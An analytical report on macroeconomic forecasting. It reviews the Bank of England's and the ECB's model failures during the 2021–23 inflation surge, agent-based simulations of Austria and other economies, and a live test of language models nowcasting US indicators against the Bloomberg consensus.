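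Staff had responded by relying less on COMPASS. They no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates, which is one of the main things a central bank needs a model for. Its main remaining role was to combine the results of other models with people's judgements and keep the accounts consistent. Staff often moved figures between models by hand, and they had too little time to re-estimate the equations. In a staff survey, people in the relevant teams had been in their current role for about three years on average, which Bernanke thought was low.

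The Bank used judgement to adjust for what its models missed. For example, MPC members came to believe that inflation was affecting wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for wages and inflation. The Bank usually carried such adjustments over to the next forecast and added new ones. Bernanke was concerned that judgements could "paper over problems with the models". If forecasters have to raise wage growth every quarter, the wage equation is probably wrong, but the published forecast does not show this. Starting each forecast from the last one made it even harder to notice that the economy had changed.

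The Bank reported in 2026 that its adjustments for persistent inflation had reduced forecast errors on average. This doesn't contradict Bernanke, because an adjustment can improve the next forecast without fixing the faulty equation. The improvement then makes fixing the equation seem less urgent.

Bank of England economists Derrick Kanngiesser and Tim Willems used the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024 to look for faulty equations. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast whenever the Bank has forecast high wage growth, for example, the Bank has probably underestimated the effect of wages on prices. The Bank seemed to have underestimated how much high wage growth and low unemployment raise inflation, and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce it. The results are sensitive to the choice of years, and a third variable could explain any of these patterns.

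### Bernanke's recommendations and the response

Bernanke made 12 recommendations. Those about models come down to four main changes.

- The Bank should assign more staff to maintaining its models, re-estimate them regularly and test them against unusual conditions.
- It should replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. The new framework should let long-run inflation expectations drift away from the target, let prices affect wages as well as the reverse, and include detailed models of energy, housing and finance.
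- Staff should regularly trace large errors to their sources and ask whether a judgement that keeps recurring points to a faulty model.
- The MPC should compare the main forecast with scenarios, which are forecasts that start from different assumptions about policy, shocks or how the economy works.

He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as bands around the main forecast.

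*The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses from economists who follow the Bank. Several asked how the Bank had let its models get into such a poor state. Others doubted that scenarios would help. Aikman questioned whether the Bank's models were reliable enough to produce them, and Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, thought the choice of scenarios would be even more arbitrary than the fan charts. Scenarios are also harder to check. If a fan chart gives inflation a 90 percent chance of staying within a band, economists can count how often it did. Aikman saw no clear way to do the same for a scenario, which is not presented as a prediction. An unnamed economist argued that the inflation surge reflected judgements about the state of the economy and the effects of the Bank's bond purchases, and that presenting forecasts differently would not have changed those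 judgements.

In 2024 the Bank of England was considering both a redeveloped COMPASS and a new semi-structural model. At the start of 2026, its forecasts still centred on COMPASS, in a revised version that had been in use since February 2025 and models energy better. Staff had also built a new model of world export prices and begun to review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. In the models used for policy advice, interest rates now affect output sooner. The Bank also publishes papers describing its models, and outside experts discussed them at forums in July 2025 and April 2026, according to the Bank's *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*.

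The MPC used to call its main forecast the committee's best collective judgement, but now presents it as a baseline that most members find reasonable.

In January 2026 the Bank still listed better models of the labour market, inflation expectations and the link between wages and prices as future work. The unexplained errors were largest in these areas, so the changes made so far would probably improve forecasts more during another energy shock than during the slow fall in inflation after one.

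### The ECB's rerun

The ECB also reran its forecasts with the actual commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates. Its models still underestimated the inflation surge, and Ciccarelli and Kornprobst give two causes.

The first simplification is linearisation. Firms pass on a larger share of a cost shock when the shock is large or inflation is already high, but a linear model uses the same share every time. A shop might absorb a 1 percent rise in its costs to avoid changing its prices, but it can't absorb a 20 percent rise. It also changes its prices more often once prices everywhere are rising.

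The second cause is that firms passed on costs more aggressively than in the past, and wages caught up with prices faster. Economists had estimated the models' equations largely on data from years of low inflation, when neither had happened on this scale. Bank of England staff found much the same in the UK.

ECB staff have estimated the error that linearisation introduces into estimates of core prices, which exclude energy and food. In the linear model, a lasting 10 percent rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.09 percent. In the non-linear model, it raises them by 0.12 to 0.22 percent, with the strongest effect when inflation is already high and employers are short of workers. The linear model therefore captures 41 to 75 percent of the effect estimated by the non-linear model.

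For a 10 percent rise, the difference is at most 0.13 percent of the price level, which hardly matters to a forecaster. For a 40 percent rise, the linear model gives 0.36 percent. The non-linear effect would be 0.48 to 0.88 percent if it grew only in proportion to the rise, and the ECB's economists expect it to grow faster. This gap is still small compared with the ECB's errors of several percentage points in 2021–23. Linearisation probably explains only part of those errors, although these figures leave out any effect on energy and food prices themselves. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst don't say how much of the remaining error each cause explains.

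ECB staff also had the benefit of hindsight, because they produced the non-linear estimates after the surge. A curve is easy to fit once the data include a large shock, but euro-area data from before 2021 included few large shocks that could have been used to estimate the curve.

### New models and machine learning at the ECB

By July 2026 the ECB had re-estimated its main models and made several other changes. Its short-term inflation models now forecast fuel, gas and electricity prices separately, because these stopped moving together after Russia invaded Ukraine. Some of its side models include measures of supply shortages, which the main models usually ignore. Staff also follow weekly indices of economic activity that draw on surveys, news coverage, Google searches and data on people's movements.

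The ECB uses machine learning mainly to estimate the risks around its inflation forecast. One method, which Michele Lenza and two colleagues published in 2025, is a quantile regression forest. It finds similar periods in the past and uses the whole range of outcomes that followed them, rather than only the average, as an ordinary random forest does. If inflation later rose above 4 percent in 15 percent of the similar periods, the forest gives a 15 percent chance of inflation above 4 percent. Economists don't have to decide in advance how energy prices or wages affect inflation, or whether the relationship is a straight line.

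A standard random forest can only reuse outcomes in its data. If inflation never exceeded 5 percent in those years, the forest will assign a probability of zero to inflation of 10 percent, and more computing power does not help with this. A model that includes economic theory can at least calculate the effect of an energy shock larger than any on record, although the calculation may be wrong.

The Bank of England has also used machine learning to look for curved relationships in wage and price setting. The results can inform judgements and scenarios, but the core models behind its main forecast are still linear.

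### The energy shock of 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted energy exports from the Gulf and gave the ECB a chance to use what it had learned. In the March 2026 scenarios for an escalating conflict in the Middle East, ECB staff assumed a higher oil price and also increased the share of the shock that firms would pass on to consumers. The more severe the scenario, the more they increased this share.

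Ciccarelli and Kornprobst describe this method but give no forecast errors for 2026, so their description isn't yet evidence that the new models are more accurate. The jump in the US survey's inflation nowcast that spring suggests forecasters elsewhere had not predicted the shock.

The Bank of England's April 2026 report contained only scenarios and no central forecast, as Taylor pointed out in *Central reservations*. This avoided one of the problems Bernanke had identified, that of giving the public a single path the MPC might not believe. It also left the Bank's staff with no main forecast to compare with the outcome.

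## Simulations of economies with many separate agents

An agent-based model (ABM) simulates a country's firms and households individually. The central-bank models that failed to predict much of the 2021–22 inflation surge instead describe them all with a few equations. The first ABM to compete with standard models at forecasting, which simulates more than eight million Austrians, predicted output and inflation about as well as an autoregression.

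### Farmer's case for simulation

J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In 2009 he and the economist Duncan Foley argued in *Nature* that the economy needs agent-based modelling. Such models can include differences between people and failures that spread from one firm to the next. They also avoid the curse of dimensionality that makes HANK models so hard to solve. A household that follows a rule of thumb doesn't have to forecast the distribution of wealth, so doubling the number of households roughly doubles the computing required.

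Farmer has a commercial interest in the argument, because he co-founded Macrocosm, which builds such simulations. He and Foley thought forecasting a whole economy with an ABM was possible but ambitious. For the next decade, economists mostly used ABMs to reproduce general patterns, such as booms and slumps, in imaginary countries.

### One quarter in the Austrian model

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria with one agent for every person and business. The version for the end of 2010 has 4.7 million people in the labour force, 4.1 million outside it and about 610,000 firms in 62 industries. The model also includes a banking sector, a government, a central bank and foreign customers. The simulation advances one quarter at a time.

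1. Everyone forecasts output and inflation with an autoregression, which the computer refits every quarter. All households and firms share the same forecast.
2. The computer adds random shocks to this forecast, and to exports, imports, government spending and the euro area's growth and inflation.
3. Each firm plans its output and price. If customers wanted 1,000 units last quarter and the firm expects the economy to grow by 0.5 percent, it plans to make 1,005. Its price depends on its costs and on expected inflation.
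4. Firms apply for loans and, in random order, hire from the people looking for work. The bank refuses loans that would leave it with too little capital or a firm with too much debt.
5. Firms produce according to fixed recipes, which set the labour, equipment and supplies needed for each unit. Whatever is scarcest limits output.
6. Customers go shopping in random order. Each is more likely to visit a firm that is large or cheap, and tries others if it has sold out. A firm left with unsold stock tends to produce less in the next quarter and may lay off workers.
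7. The computer updates everyone's accounts. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, the bank writes off the bad debt, and a new firm takes its place.

Most of the model's numbers come from official statistics. The production recipes come from input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The census and business registers supply the numbers of people and firms, and government accounts supply the tax rates. Austrian law sets unemployment benefit at 55 percent of previous take-home pay. Poledna and colleagues had to estimate relatively few numbers from past movements in the economy, mainly those for foreign trade, government spending and interest rates.

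Each forecast was the average of 500 runs of the simulation with different random shocks. Every run started with the simulation set to match Austria's economy in a chosen quarter and continued for up to three years.

### How accurate the Austrian model was

Poledna and colleagues made forecasts from 39 starting points between 2010 and 2019 and compared them with forecasts from other models. The table gives the RMSE for the level of GDP, in percent. The error-correction model is a VAR that also includes long-run relationships between the variables.

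| Quarters ahead | ABM | Autoregression | VAR | Error-correction model | DSGE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
| 12 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 |

Three years ahead, the ABM's error was 49 percent smaller than the VAR's, but the autoregression's was 50 percent smaller, so the VAR was easy to beat at that horizon. The VAR had 72 coefficients and no shrinkage, and the first version had only 53 quarters of data to estimate them from. The error-correction model, which contains no households or firms, was the most accurate method at every horizon, although it did worse than the VAR on inflation at most horizons.

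Even the 49 percent gap is not statistically significant. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time, because ten years contain only three separate three-year periods. The ABM outperformed the VAR most clearly on interest rates, where its errors were 38 to 64 percent smaller in forecasts one year or more ahead. For exports and inflation, its advantage was significant only in forecasts two quarters ahead.

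The autoregression is harder to beat. The next table shows RMSEs relative to the autoregression's, with asterisks marking differences significant at the 5 percent level.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | ABM | DSGE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Output | 4 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Output | 12 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.00 | 1.14* |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.99* | 1.10 |
| Inflation | 12 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
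| Household consumption | 1 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Household consumption | 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Household consumption | 12 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Investment | 1 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Investment | 12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.04 | 2.48* |
| Interest rate | 4 | 0.98 | 3.01* |
| Interest rate | 12 | 1.00 | 2.80* |

Across all five variables and five horizons, the ABM beat the autoregression in 8 of 25 comparisons. The only significant difference was a 1.5 percent smaller error for inflation a year ahead, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 25. The DSGE model was much worse at forecasting interest rates. It seemed better at forecasting household consumption, but that difference could be luck. Poledna and colleagues tested both models against the autoregression but not against each other.

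The near-tie may arise because everyone in the simulation forecasts with an autoregression, and firms plan to expand at the rate it predicts. As long as firms can find enough workers, supplies and credit, output then grows at about that rate. The ABM therefore partly reproduces the forecasts of a formula very similar to its benchmark.

Better information about trade and government spending improved the forecasts far more than the choice of model did. When Poledna and colleagues gave both models the actual paths of exports, imports and government spending, the error for GDP three years ahead fell from 2.97 to 1.26 percent for the ABM and from 2.89 to 1.44 percent for the autoregression. Real forecasters don't have those paths, so these figures show only how much perfect assumptions about them would help.

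The ABM automatically forecasts individual industries, which an autoregression of GDP can't do. One quarter ahead, its error for construction was 24 percent smaller than that of a VAR of ten sectors, and two years ahead it was 8 percent smaller. For real estate three years ahead, its error was 3.7 times the VAR's. Much of that sector's output is an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, which the simulation doesn't model.

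The test was also easier than real forecasting. Poledna and colleagues used final, revised data throughout, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late, and some forecasts starting in 2010 relied on the 2011 census, although this probably matters little for the number of pensioners.

Economists have since extended the model to all 38 OECD countries. The new version adds housing markets and a more detailed credit market, and gives households different incomes, wealth and spending habits. It forecast better than both the original ABM and a first-order autoregression, by a highly significant margin, whereas the original only tied with the autoregression. But a first-order autoregression, which uses only the latest value of each variable, is a weak benchmark. Beating it doesn't show that the model could beat a survey of forecasters,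 a VAR with shrinkage or a central bank. The results from the 38 countries are also weaker evidence than 38 independent tests would be, because global shocks hit many of the countries at once.

### Forecasting from a single input–output table

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) examines how little information an agent-based model needs. Its simulation of Austria has only about 2,000 workers and starts from the size of the labour force, an estimate of the normal unemployment rate and one year's input–output table for 64 industries.

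The agents in this simulation don't form expectations. Workers start a firm when they see unmet demand, and a firm closes when its wealth falls below zero. Prices and wages adjust by half a percent a month. The program subsidises production and then withdraws the subsidies over 20 to 25 simulated years, until about 340 firms reproduce the pattern in the table. The simulation then runs for another 12 months, and the growth trend in those months is the forecast for the following year. Jaraiz averaged 12 runs for each forecast and left out any in which the economy collapsed.

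For 2011–2019, the forecasts of Austrian growth had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.22 percentage points. Excluding 2012–2015, when the euro-area debt crisis and its aftermath held growth down, the MAE was 0.42 points. A companion paper, *The Free-Market Algorithm* (Jaraiz, 2026), compares these figures with 0.91 and 0.48 points for the best professional forecaster, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO).

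The 0.91 does not match the yearly forecasts he lists in the first paper. Those give WIFO an MAE of 0.58 points over the nine years, less than half the simulation's. The table uses the yearly forecasts for WIFO and for the average of seven institutions, including the IMF and the Austrian central bank. The last row is for a constant forecast of 2 percent growth every year.

| Forecaster | All nine years | Without 2012–15 | 2012–15 only |
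|---|---|---|---|
| Input–output simulation | 1.22 | 0.42 | 2.22 |
| WIFO | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Average of seven institutions | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Always 2 percent | 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

Leaving out the crisis years almost reverses the ranking. A constant forecast of 2 percent would have been more accurate than all seven institutions over the five remaining years, but less accurate than all of them over the full nine. Without the years of weak growth, the best strategy is to predict normal growth every time, and the simulation nearly does that. For 2012–15 it predicted growth of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 percent a year, while actual growth was between zero and 1.1 percent.

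Jaraiz accepts that he sorted the years with hindsight and that a forecaster could not have done so in advance. He argues that the simulation predicts what the economy would do without outside shocks, and that he chose which years to leave out based on documented events, not the size of the errors. The sorting is still flexible, because he counts 2019 as a normal year for Austria but attributes the simulation's large error for Germany that year to the trade war. He says that the institutions also failed in the crisis years. All of them expected growth of about 1 percent in 2013, when he reports that output fell, but their average error over the four years was less than a third of the simulation's.

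The comparison is inexact because Jaraiz measured the simulation's errors against Eurostat's growth figures, while his list of institutional forecasts uses outcomes from Statistics Austria, which differ by up to several tenths of a percentage point. Measured against Eurostat's figures, the constant 2 percent forecast had an error of 0.54 points in the five normal years, slightly larger than the simulation's. The simulation also used a table covering the whole of the previous year, which could not yet have existed when the institutions published their forecasts between October and December of that year.

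The method did worse for other countries. Over the same nine years, the MAE was 1.27 points for Sweden and 3.68 for Germany, where the simulation overestimated growth every year. For France it predicted growth of 11.7 percent in 2017 and a fall of 9.9 percent in 2018. Jaraiz left those two years out of his French average of 2.76 points; including them raises it to about 4.5. He attributes the general overestimation to a feedback loop in which households' purchases raise their wealth, and greater wealth makes them buy more.

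Jaraiz concludes that the input–output table matters more than the rules of behaviour, because two agent-based models (ABMs) with very different rules both forecast Austria well from such tables. But an autoregression matched the larger ABM without using a table, so the forecasts are not good evidence that the tables made the ABMs accurate.

### Household behaviour learned from surveys

A programmer can also let a computer learn the rules from data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a US survey that interviews the same households several times about their spending. One network predicts a household's consumption from its characteristics, recent changes in its circumstances and what it spent at an earlier interview. Another predicts hours of work in the same way. The researchers trained both networks on data from 2014–18 and tested them on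 data from 2020–24.

The predicted and actual distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9 percent. To calculate this, Mi and colleagues sorted households into spending ranges, took the smaller of the predicted and actual shares of households in each range, and added up the smaller shares.

The overlap can be high even when predictions for individual households are wrong. If the network swapped the spending of a rich household and a poor one but was otherwise correct, the overlap would still be 100 percent. The network also starts from each household's previous spending, which already reflects most of the differences between households. Predicting changes in spending is a harder test, and the network's typical error on it was 88 percent of the standard deviation of those changes. Predicting the average change for every household would give an error of 100 percent. For changes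 in working hours, the network's error was 94 percent.

The overlap for hours worked was lower, at 78 percent, partly because the network predicts too few people out of work. In the data, 24 percent of people worked no hours, but only 7 percent of the predictions were below zero, which the simulation would treat as not working.

To forecast the whole economy, Mi and colleagues combined these households with a single firm, a bank and a government that follows its recorded policies. They tried 512 sets of values for the remaining parameters and kept the one that best matched US data for 2015–19. In new runs over the same years, the error score, which allows for how much each series normally varies, was 1.31. The score for 2020–25 was 3.70, nearly three times as high. The simulation missed the 2020 slump, as any model without advance knowledge of the pandemic would have. Choosing the best parameter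 values cut the score by 33 percent for 2015–19 but by only 17 percent for 2020–25.

Mi and colleagues also made forecasts one year ahead, starting from the latest actual figures each time. For 2024, these were within 0.8 percent of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital, which change by only a few percent a year. US output grew by a little under 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024. A forecast of no growth would have missed the 2024 level by less than 3 percent, and repeating 2023's growth rate would have missed it by only about 0.1 percent. The simulation's error for output may have been smaller than 0.8 percent, since that figure is an upper limit for all three series. Even so, the result does not show forecasting skill, because growth hardly changed that year.

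Mi and colleagues compared their simulation with their own version of a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler, designed to study government debt and pensions. In forecasts that started from 2014 and ran without updates, their simulation had a typical error of 7 percent for the level of consumption in 2020–24, compared with 30 percent for Gertler's model. For annual output growth, the errors were almost the same, at 2.71 and 2.66 percentage points. Mi and colleagues did not test an autoregression.

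### Simulating a shock that has already begun

An ABM may be more useful once forecasters know what kind of shock has hit the economy. In April 2020, during Austria's first lockdown, Poledna and colleagues published a simulation of its effects. They used unemployment data to estimate how far each industry had shut down, took forecasts of foreign trade from the firm Oxford Economics, and added the government's wage subsidies. The simulation showed output falling by slightly more than 6 percent in 2020, and it actually fell by 6.6 percent.

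This is better evidence than a test on past data, because nobody yet knew the outcome. But the scenario assumed that restrictions would end in mid-May, and Austria imposed new ones in the autumn, so the close match was partly luck. The simulation also showed growth of just over 2.5 percent in 2021, while Jaraiz gives the actual figure as 4.6 percent.

Jaraiz simulated the same pandemic afterwards, with a separate limit on each industry's activity for each of 19 months. Simulated output fell by 4.6 percent in the first year and rose by 13.5 percent in the second, because new firms rushed to supply the unmet demand. Real firms faced supply shortages and uncertainty that the simulation lacked.

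Mi and colleagues simulated cuts of 4, 8 and 12 percent in US working hours in 2020. With the 8 percent cut, simulated output fell by 3.3 percent and then grew by 5.2 percent in 2021, close to the actual 6.1 percent. Simulated consumption grew by only 3.1 percent in the recovery, while actual consumption grew by 8.5 percent. They chose the size of the cut, so the recovery is a better test of the model than the slump.

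These exercises are scenarios of the kind Bernanke recommended to the Bank of England. Detail that does little for ordinary forecasts is useful here, because a lockdown closes restaurants but leaves most food factories open. An autoregression of GDP cannot use that information. A forecaster could adjust its output by judgement, but would have to estimate by hand how the loss of restaurant sales affects farmers, breweries and laundries.

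### Many people, simple behaviour

The Austrian model has millions of households, but they behave much alike. Each plans to spend the same share of its income, about 94 percent, on the same mix of goods, which meets Gorman's condition for replacing all households with one. Everyone also has the same forecast and pays the same income tax rate, although Austria's actual rates rise with income. The households differ in their jobs and incomes, but the model omits the differences in saving that motivated HANK models.

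Each agent-based model makes different simplifications. In Jaraiz's model, firms can appear and disappear freely, but no agent has expectations. In Mi and colleagues' model, households respond differently to changes in income, but there is only one firm. The 38-country model allows spending habits to differ, which adds parameters to fit.

Sargent's objection that there are countless ways to be wrong applies to rules of behaviour as well as to beliefs. The economist Christopher Sims wrote in 1980 of a "wilderness of bounded rationality". An ABM with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any pattern in the data. Poledna and colleagues limited this freedom by taking most numbers from official statistics and letting people forecast only with a simple rule that they keep refitting. But statistics don't show how a firm plans its output or how a shopper picks a shop, and some of the numbers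 are rough guesses, such as one foreign customer for every two Austrian firms. Jaraiz stresses that his model has no estimated parameters, but he still had to choose values for many, including how fast prices move and how much stock firms hold.

Reproducing a familiar pattern is a weak test of such choices. In Jaraiz's simulation, 87.6 percent of Austrian firms have fewer than ten employees, close to the actual 87.4 percent. He presents this as a striking success because he used no data on firm sizes. But the simulation gives nearly the same share for Germany, 88.3 percent, where the actual figure is 82.0. If it produces about 88 percent for every country, it will match some of them by chance.

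Out-of-sample forecasts are a better test, but matching an autoregression's accuracy can't show which rules are right, since quite different rules could forecast equally well. Comparing individual decisions with survey data, as Mi and colleagues did, is more informative. Their result for changes in spending shows that even a trained network is far from predicting what one household will do.

Fixed rules are most problematic when policy changes. Households in the Austrian model spend the same share of a temporary tax rebate as of a permanent tax cut, which is the kind of mistake described in the Lucas critique. They adapt in part, because they keep updating their forecasts of growth and inflation. A rule learned from data has the same weakness if it stays fixed. The network that Mi and colleagues trained on data from 2014–18 was not exposed to tax systems very different from those of that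 period. Moll proposes instead that households still choose the best option but forecast prices in simple ways.

Mi and colleagues nevertheless used their simulation to choose policies. They let a language model propose taxes, try them out in the simulation and pick the best. In a scenario with an epidemic, simulated GDP in 2025 was 10.3 percent higher than when the language model chose taxes without trying them out, mainly because the simulated people worked 15 percent more hours. But Mi and colleagues measured this gain in the same simulation that the language model had used to try out the taxes, so a better result was to be expected. The gain would carry over to a real economy only if real people responded to taxes as the simulated ones did.

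Mi and colleagues also compared the simulated effects of extra government borrowing with those in Gertler's model. In both models, heavy early borrowing raised consumption and reduced investment. In Gertler's model, the stock of productive capital then fell by 1.5 percent and output by 0.5 percent. In the simulation, capital stayed the same and output rose slightly. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which model is right, because nobody has observed what would have happened with more borrowing.

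The evidence supports part of Farmer's case. Large simulations of whole economies now run in reasonable time, use real data and can trace a shock from one industry to another. But the evidence does not yet suggest that more detail will greatly improve forecasts of growth and inflation. Poledna and colleagues, who thank Farmer for his inspiration, do not claim that their model forecasts better than an autoregression or a DSGE model. They see matching those models as a necessary first step, and hope eventually to monitor economies in real time with larger versions run on supercomputers.

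### How central banks use agent-based models

Central banks have taken up ABMs mostly for purposes other than forecasting. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 central banks, along with institutions such as the IMF, whose staff have worked on ABMs. It counts any paper with at least one author from such an institution, and includes many models of networks between banks that other economists might not call agent-based. Since the 2007–09 financial crisis, most of this research has been about financial stability. Studies of price stability appeared only from 2016.

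Researchers often use these simulations to study how trouble at one bank spreads to others, which a model with a single representative bank cannot show. They simulate a failure, work out which other banks lose money on their loans to the failed bank, and check whether any of those fail in turn. If banks have to sell assets quickly, prices fall, and banks with no direct link to the first one lose money too.

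These simulations can also reveal side effects of regulation. In a 2011 model from Austria's central bank, a ban on short selling (betting that prices will fall) made markets calmer on most days but extreme losses more likely. A tax on transactions made crashes rarer but everyday price swings larger.

Some central-bank researchers have moved closer to forecasting with agent-based models. Jaraiz cites the Bank of Canada's CANVAS model and software from the Bank of Italy, which both build on the Austrian work. Borsos and colleagues recommend that central banks use agent-based models alongside their existing ones.

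## Live tests of language models as economic forecasters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use budget speeches, news reports and central-bank minutes as well as figures. In a live test on US data in 2025–26, the best of four models nowcast about as well as a consensus of professional economists, and the other three did worse. Language models can also write the code for conventional forecasting models, which makes those models cheaper to build, but there is little evidence so far that it makes forecasts more accurate.

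### Data contamination

An economist can test an autoregression on 2015 by hiding all the data after 2014. This doesn't work for a language model whose training text includes articles about 2015. Asked to forecast inflation for that year, it may reproduce the published figure. Researchers call this data contamination, and it can make a model with no forecasting ability look excellent. Even a model that can't reproduce exact figures will seem to forecast 2020 well if its training text mentions the pandemic.

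Researchers can tell a model to pretend that it is still 2014, but Xin Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that such instructions only partly suppress facts from after the chosen date, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports. Researchers can instead test a model on events after its training ended, but then they have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date. A model with web search can also look up the answer. When Zhao and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 keep nowcasting after an official release, its estimates of US unemployment moved from about 4.4 percent to the published 4.3 percent within a day. The only sure solution is to record forecasts before the figure exists.

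### How LiveMacroEval works

Zhao and colleagues ran a live test called LiveMacroEval. They gave web search to four models: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion and 80 billion parameters. Every hour, each model nowcast sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and housing starts. The nowcasts began in the last week of the month being estimated and stopped at the official release. The test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

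The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists just before each release. The main score, calculated in four steps, measures whether a model's departures from this consensus would have helped predict the stock market's reaction.

1. Subtract the consensus from the model's last nowcast, and divide by the typical size of past surprises in that indicator. This gives the surprise that the model predicts.
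2. Multiply it by the market's usual response to such a surprise, estimated from releases between 2010 and 2025. When consumer price inflation was one standard deviation higher than expected, for example, share prices fell by about 0.11 percent.
3. Compare the result with the actual change in share prices from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it.
4. Add up the squared errors over all releases, and do the same for the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and so no change in share prices.

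If *M* is the model's total and *C* is the consensus's, then

score = (*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*).

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and a positive score means it did better. Suppose a model predicts an inflation surprise of two standard deviations, which implies a 0.22 percent fall in share prices. If prices fall by 0.30 percent, the squared errors are 0.0064 for the model and 0.09 for the consensus, and the score for that release is +0.87. If prices rise by 0.10 percent instead, the score is −0.82.

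The method combines indicators measured in different units and gives more weight to those that investors care about. But share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so a model that predicted every figure exactly would still score below 1, and a wrong nowcast can raise the score if the market happens to move the right way. Two indicators, consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers, carry 61 percent of the weight, and each had only about five releases in the test.

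### Results against the consensus

The third column of the table converts each score into *M* divided by *C*. The last column shows how often a model predicted the direction of the market's move, where a coin toss would get 50 percent. Large moves count for more in this measure.

| Forecaster | Score | Squared error relative to consensus | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.99 | 57% |
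| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 1.06 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 1.06 | 43% |
| Time-series formula | −0.118 | 1.27 | – |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 1.28 | 57% |

GPT-5 tied with the consensus. Its tiny lead disappears, and its score becomes −0.017, if the score uses the median of its nowcasts from the day before each release. The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they cover uncertainty about the market's usual response but not chance differences in which months the test included.

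Three of the four language models beat the time-series formula, an autoregression that also uses its own past errors. But the formula forecast only once per window, at the start, while the language models could use several more weeks of news. The comparison shows that this news was useful, but it doesn't show that a language model uses it better than a formula would.

The next table gives the scores by theme for the two models with the best results in a single theme. Zhao and colleagues also split the overall score into each indicator's contribution, and the last column adds up these contributions for the average of the four models.

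| Theme | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | Average model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | +0.057 | −0.001 | −0.0010 |
| Demand and inflation | −0.003 | −0.034 | −0.0394 |
| Labour market | about 0 | −0.026 | −0.0030 |
| Housing | −0.021 | +0.060 | −0.0005 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models clearly beat the consensus on production and housing, but a different model did best in each, and the average model was slightly worse than the consensus in all four themes. Nobody could have known beforehand which model to use for which indicator.

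The models did worst on inflation and retail sales. The consensus is hard to beat on inflation, and it was within 0.1 percentage points of actual consumer price inflation in four of the five months. The models also missed sudden changes, such as the 1.7 percent rise in retail sales in March 2026. The consensus for that month was 1.4 percent, and the four models' last nowcasts were between 0.4 and 0.6 percent.

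March was also the month when higher energy prices pushed inflation up to 3.3 percent. Qwen3-80B's nowcasts stayed close to 2.7 percent throughout. GPT-5's had a median of 2.5 percent in the week before 8 April. On that day, a report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting both pointed to higher inflation. GPT-5 then raised its estimate, and its last nowcast was 3.3 percent. Its consumer price nowcasts added 0.0088 to its overall score, which would otherwise have been about −0.005.

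### Results against the Federal Reserve banks

Several regional Federal Reserve banks publish nowcasts of GDP, inflation or unemployment. To compare these nowcasts with the models', Zhao and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Every hour they staked $1 on the range that contained each forecaster's latest nowcast. A contract bought at $0.11 pays about $9 per dollar staked if it wins, so a forecaster scores higher by being right before other traders are.

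- For GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, all four models made money. The New York Fed did best, three models beat the Atlanta Fed, and GPT-5 finished behind it. The St. Louis Fed lost money.
- For inflation, the Cleveland Fed gained 92 percent and the Bloomberg consensus 44 percent. The Qwen models gained 11 percent and 1 percent, while GPT-5 lost 40 percent and Claude lost 72 percent.
- For unemployment, Claude did best, followed by GPT-5 and then the Chicago Fed, which both lost money. The consensus and both Qwen models lost every bet.

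These results are much weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets in one GDP window, but they all depended on one official figure. The inflation and unemployment results depend on two figures each. The bets are also all or nothing, so a forecaster who is consistently 0.1 points out on unemployment loses every bet. The Cleveland Fed's lead on inflation is easier to explain, because its model uses daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices, which were driving inflation at the time.

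### Whether the models copied published forecasts

A model with web search could find the consensus forecast or a Federal Reserve nowcast and repeat it. Zhao and colleagues looked for three signs of such copying.

- A copier's nowcasts should end up close to the published forecast. The models' last nowcasts differed from the Bloomberg consensus by a median of 0.42 standard deviations of a typical surprise, and the gap hardly narrowed as the release approached.
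- A copier should change its nowcast when the published forecast changes. The daily changes were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.11 in size and as many negative correlations as positive ones.
- A copier's largest changes should come soon after a Federal Reserve bank updates its nowcast. GPT-5's did not.

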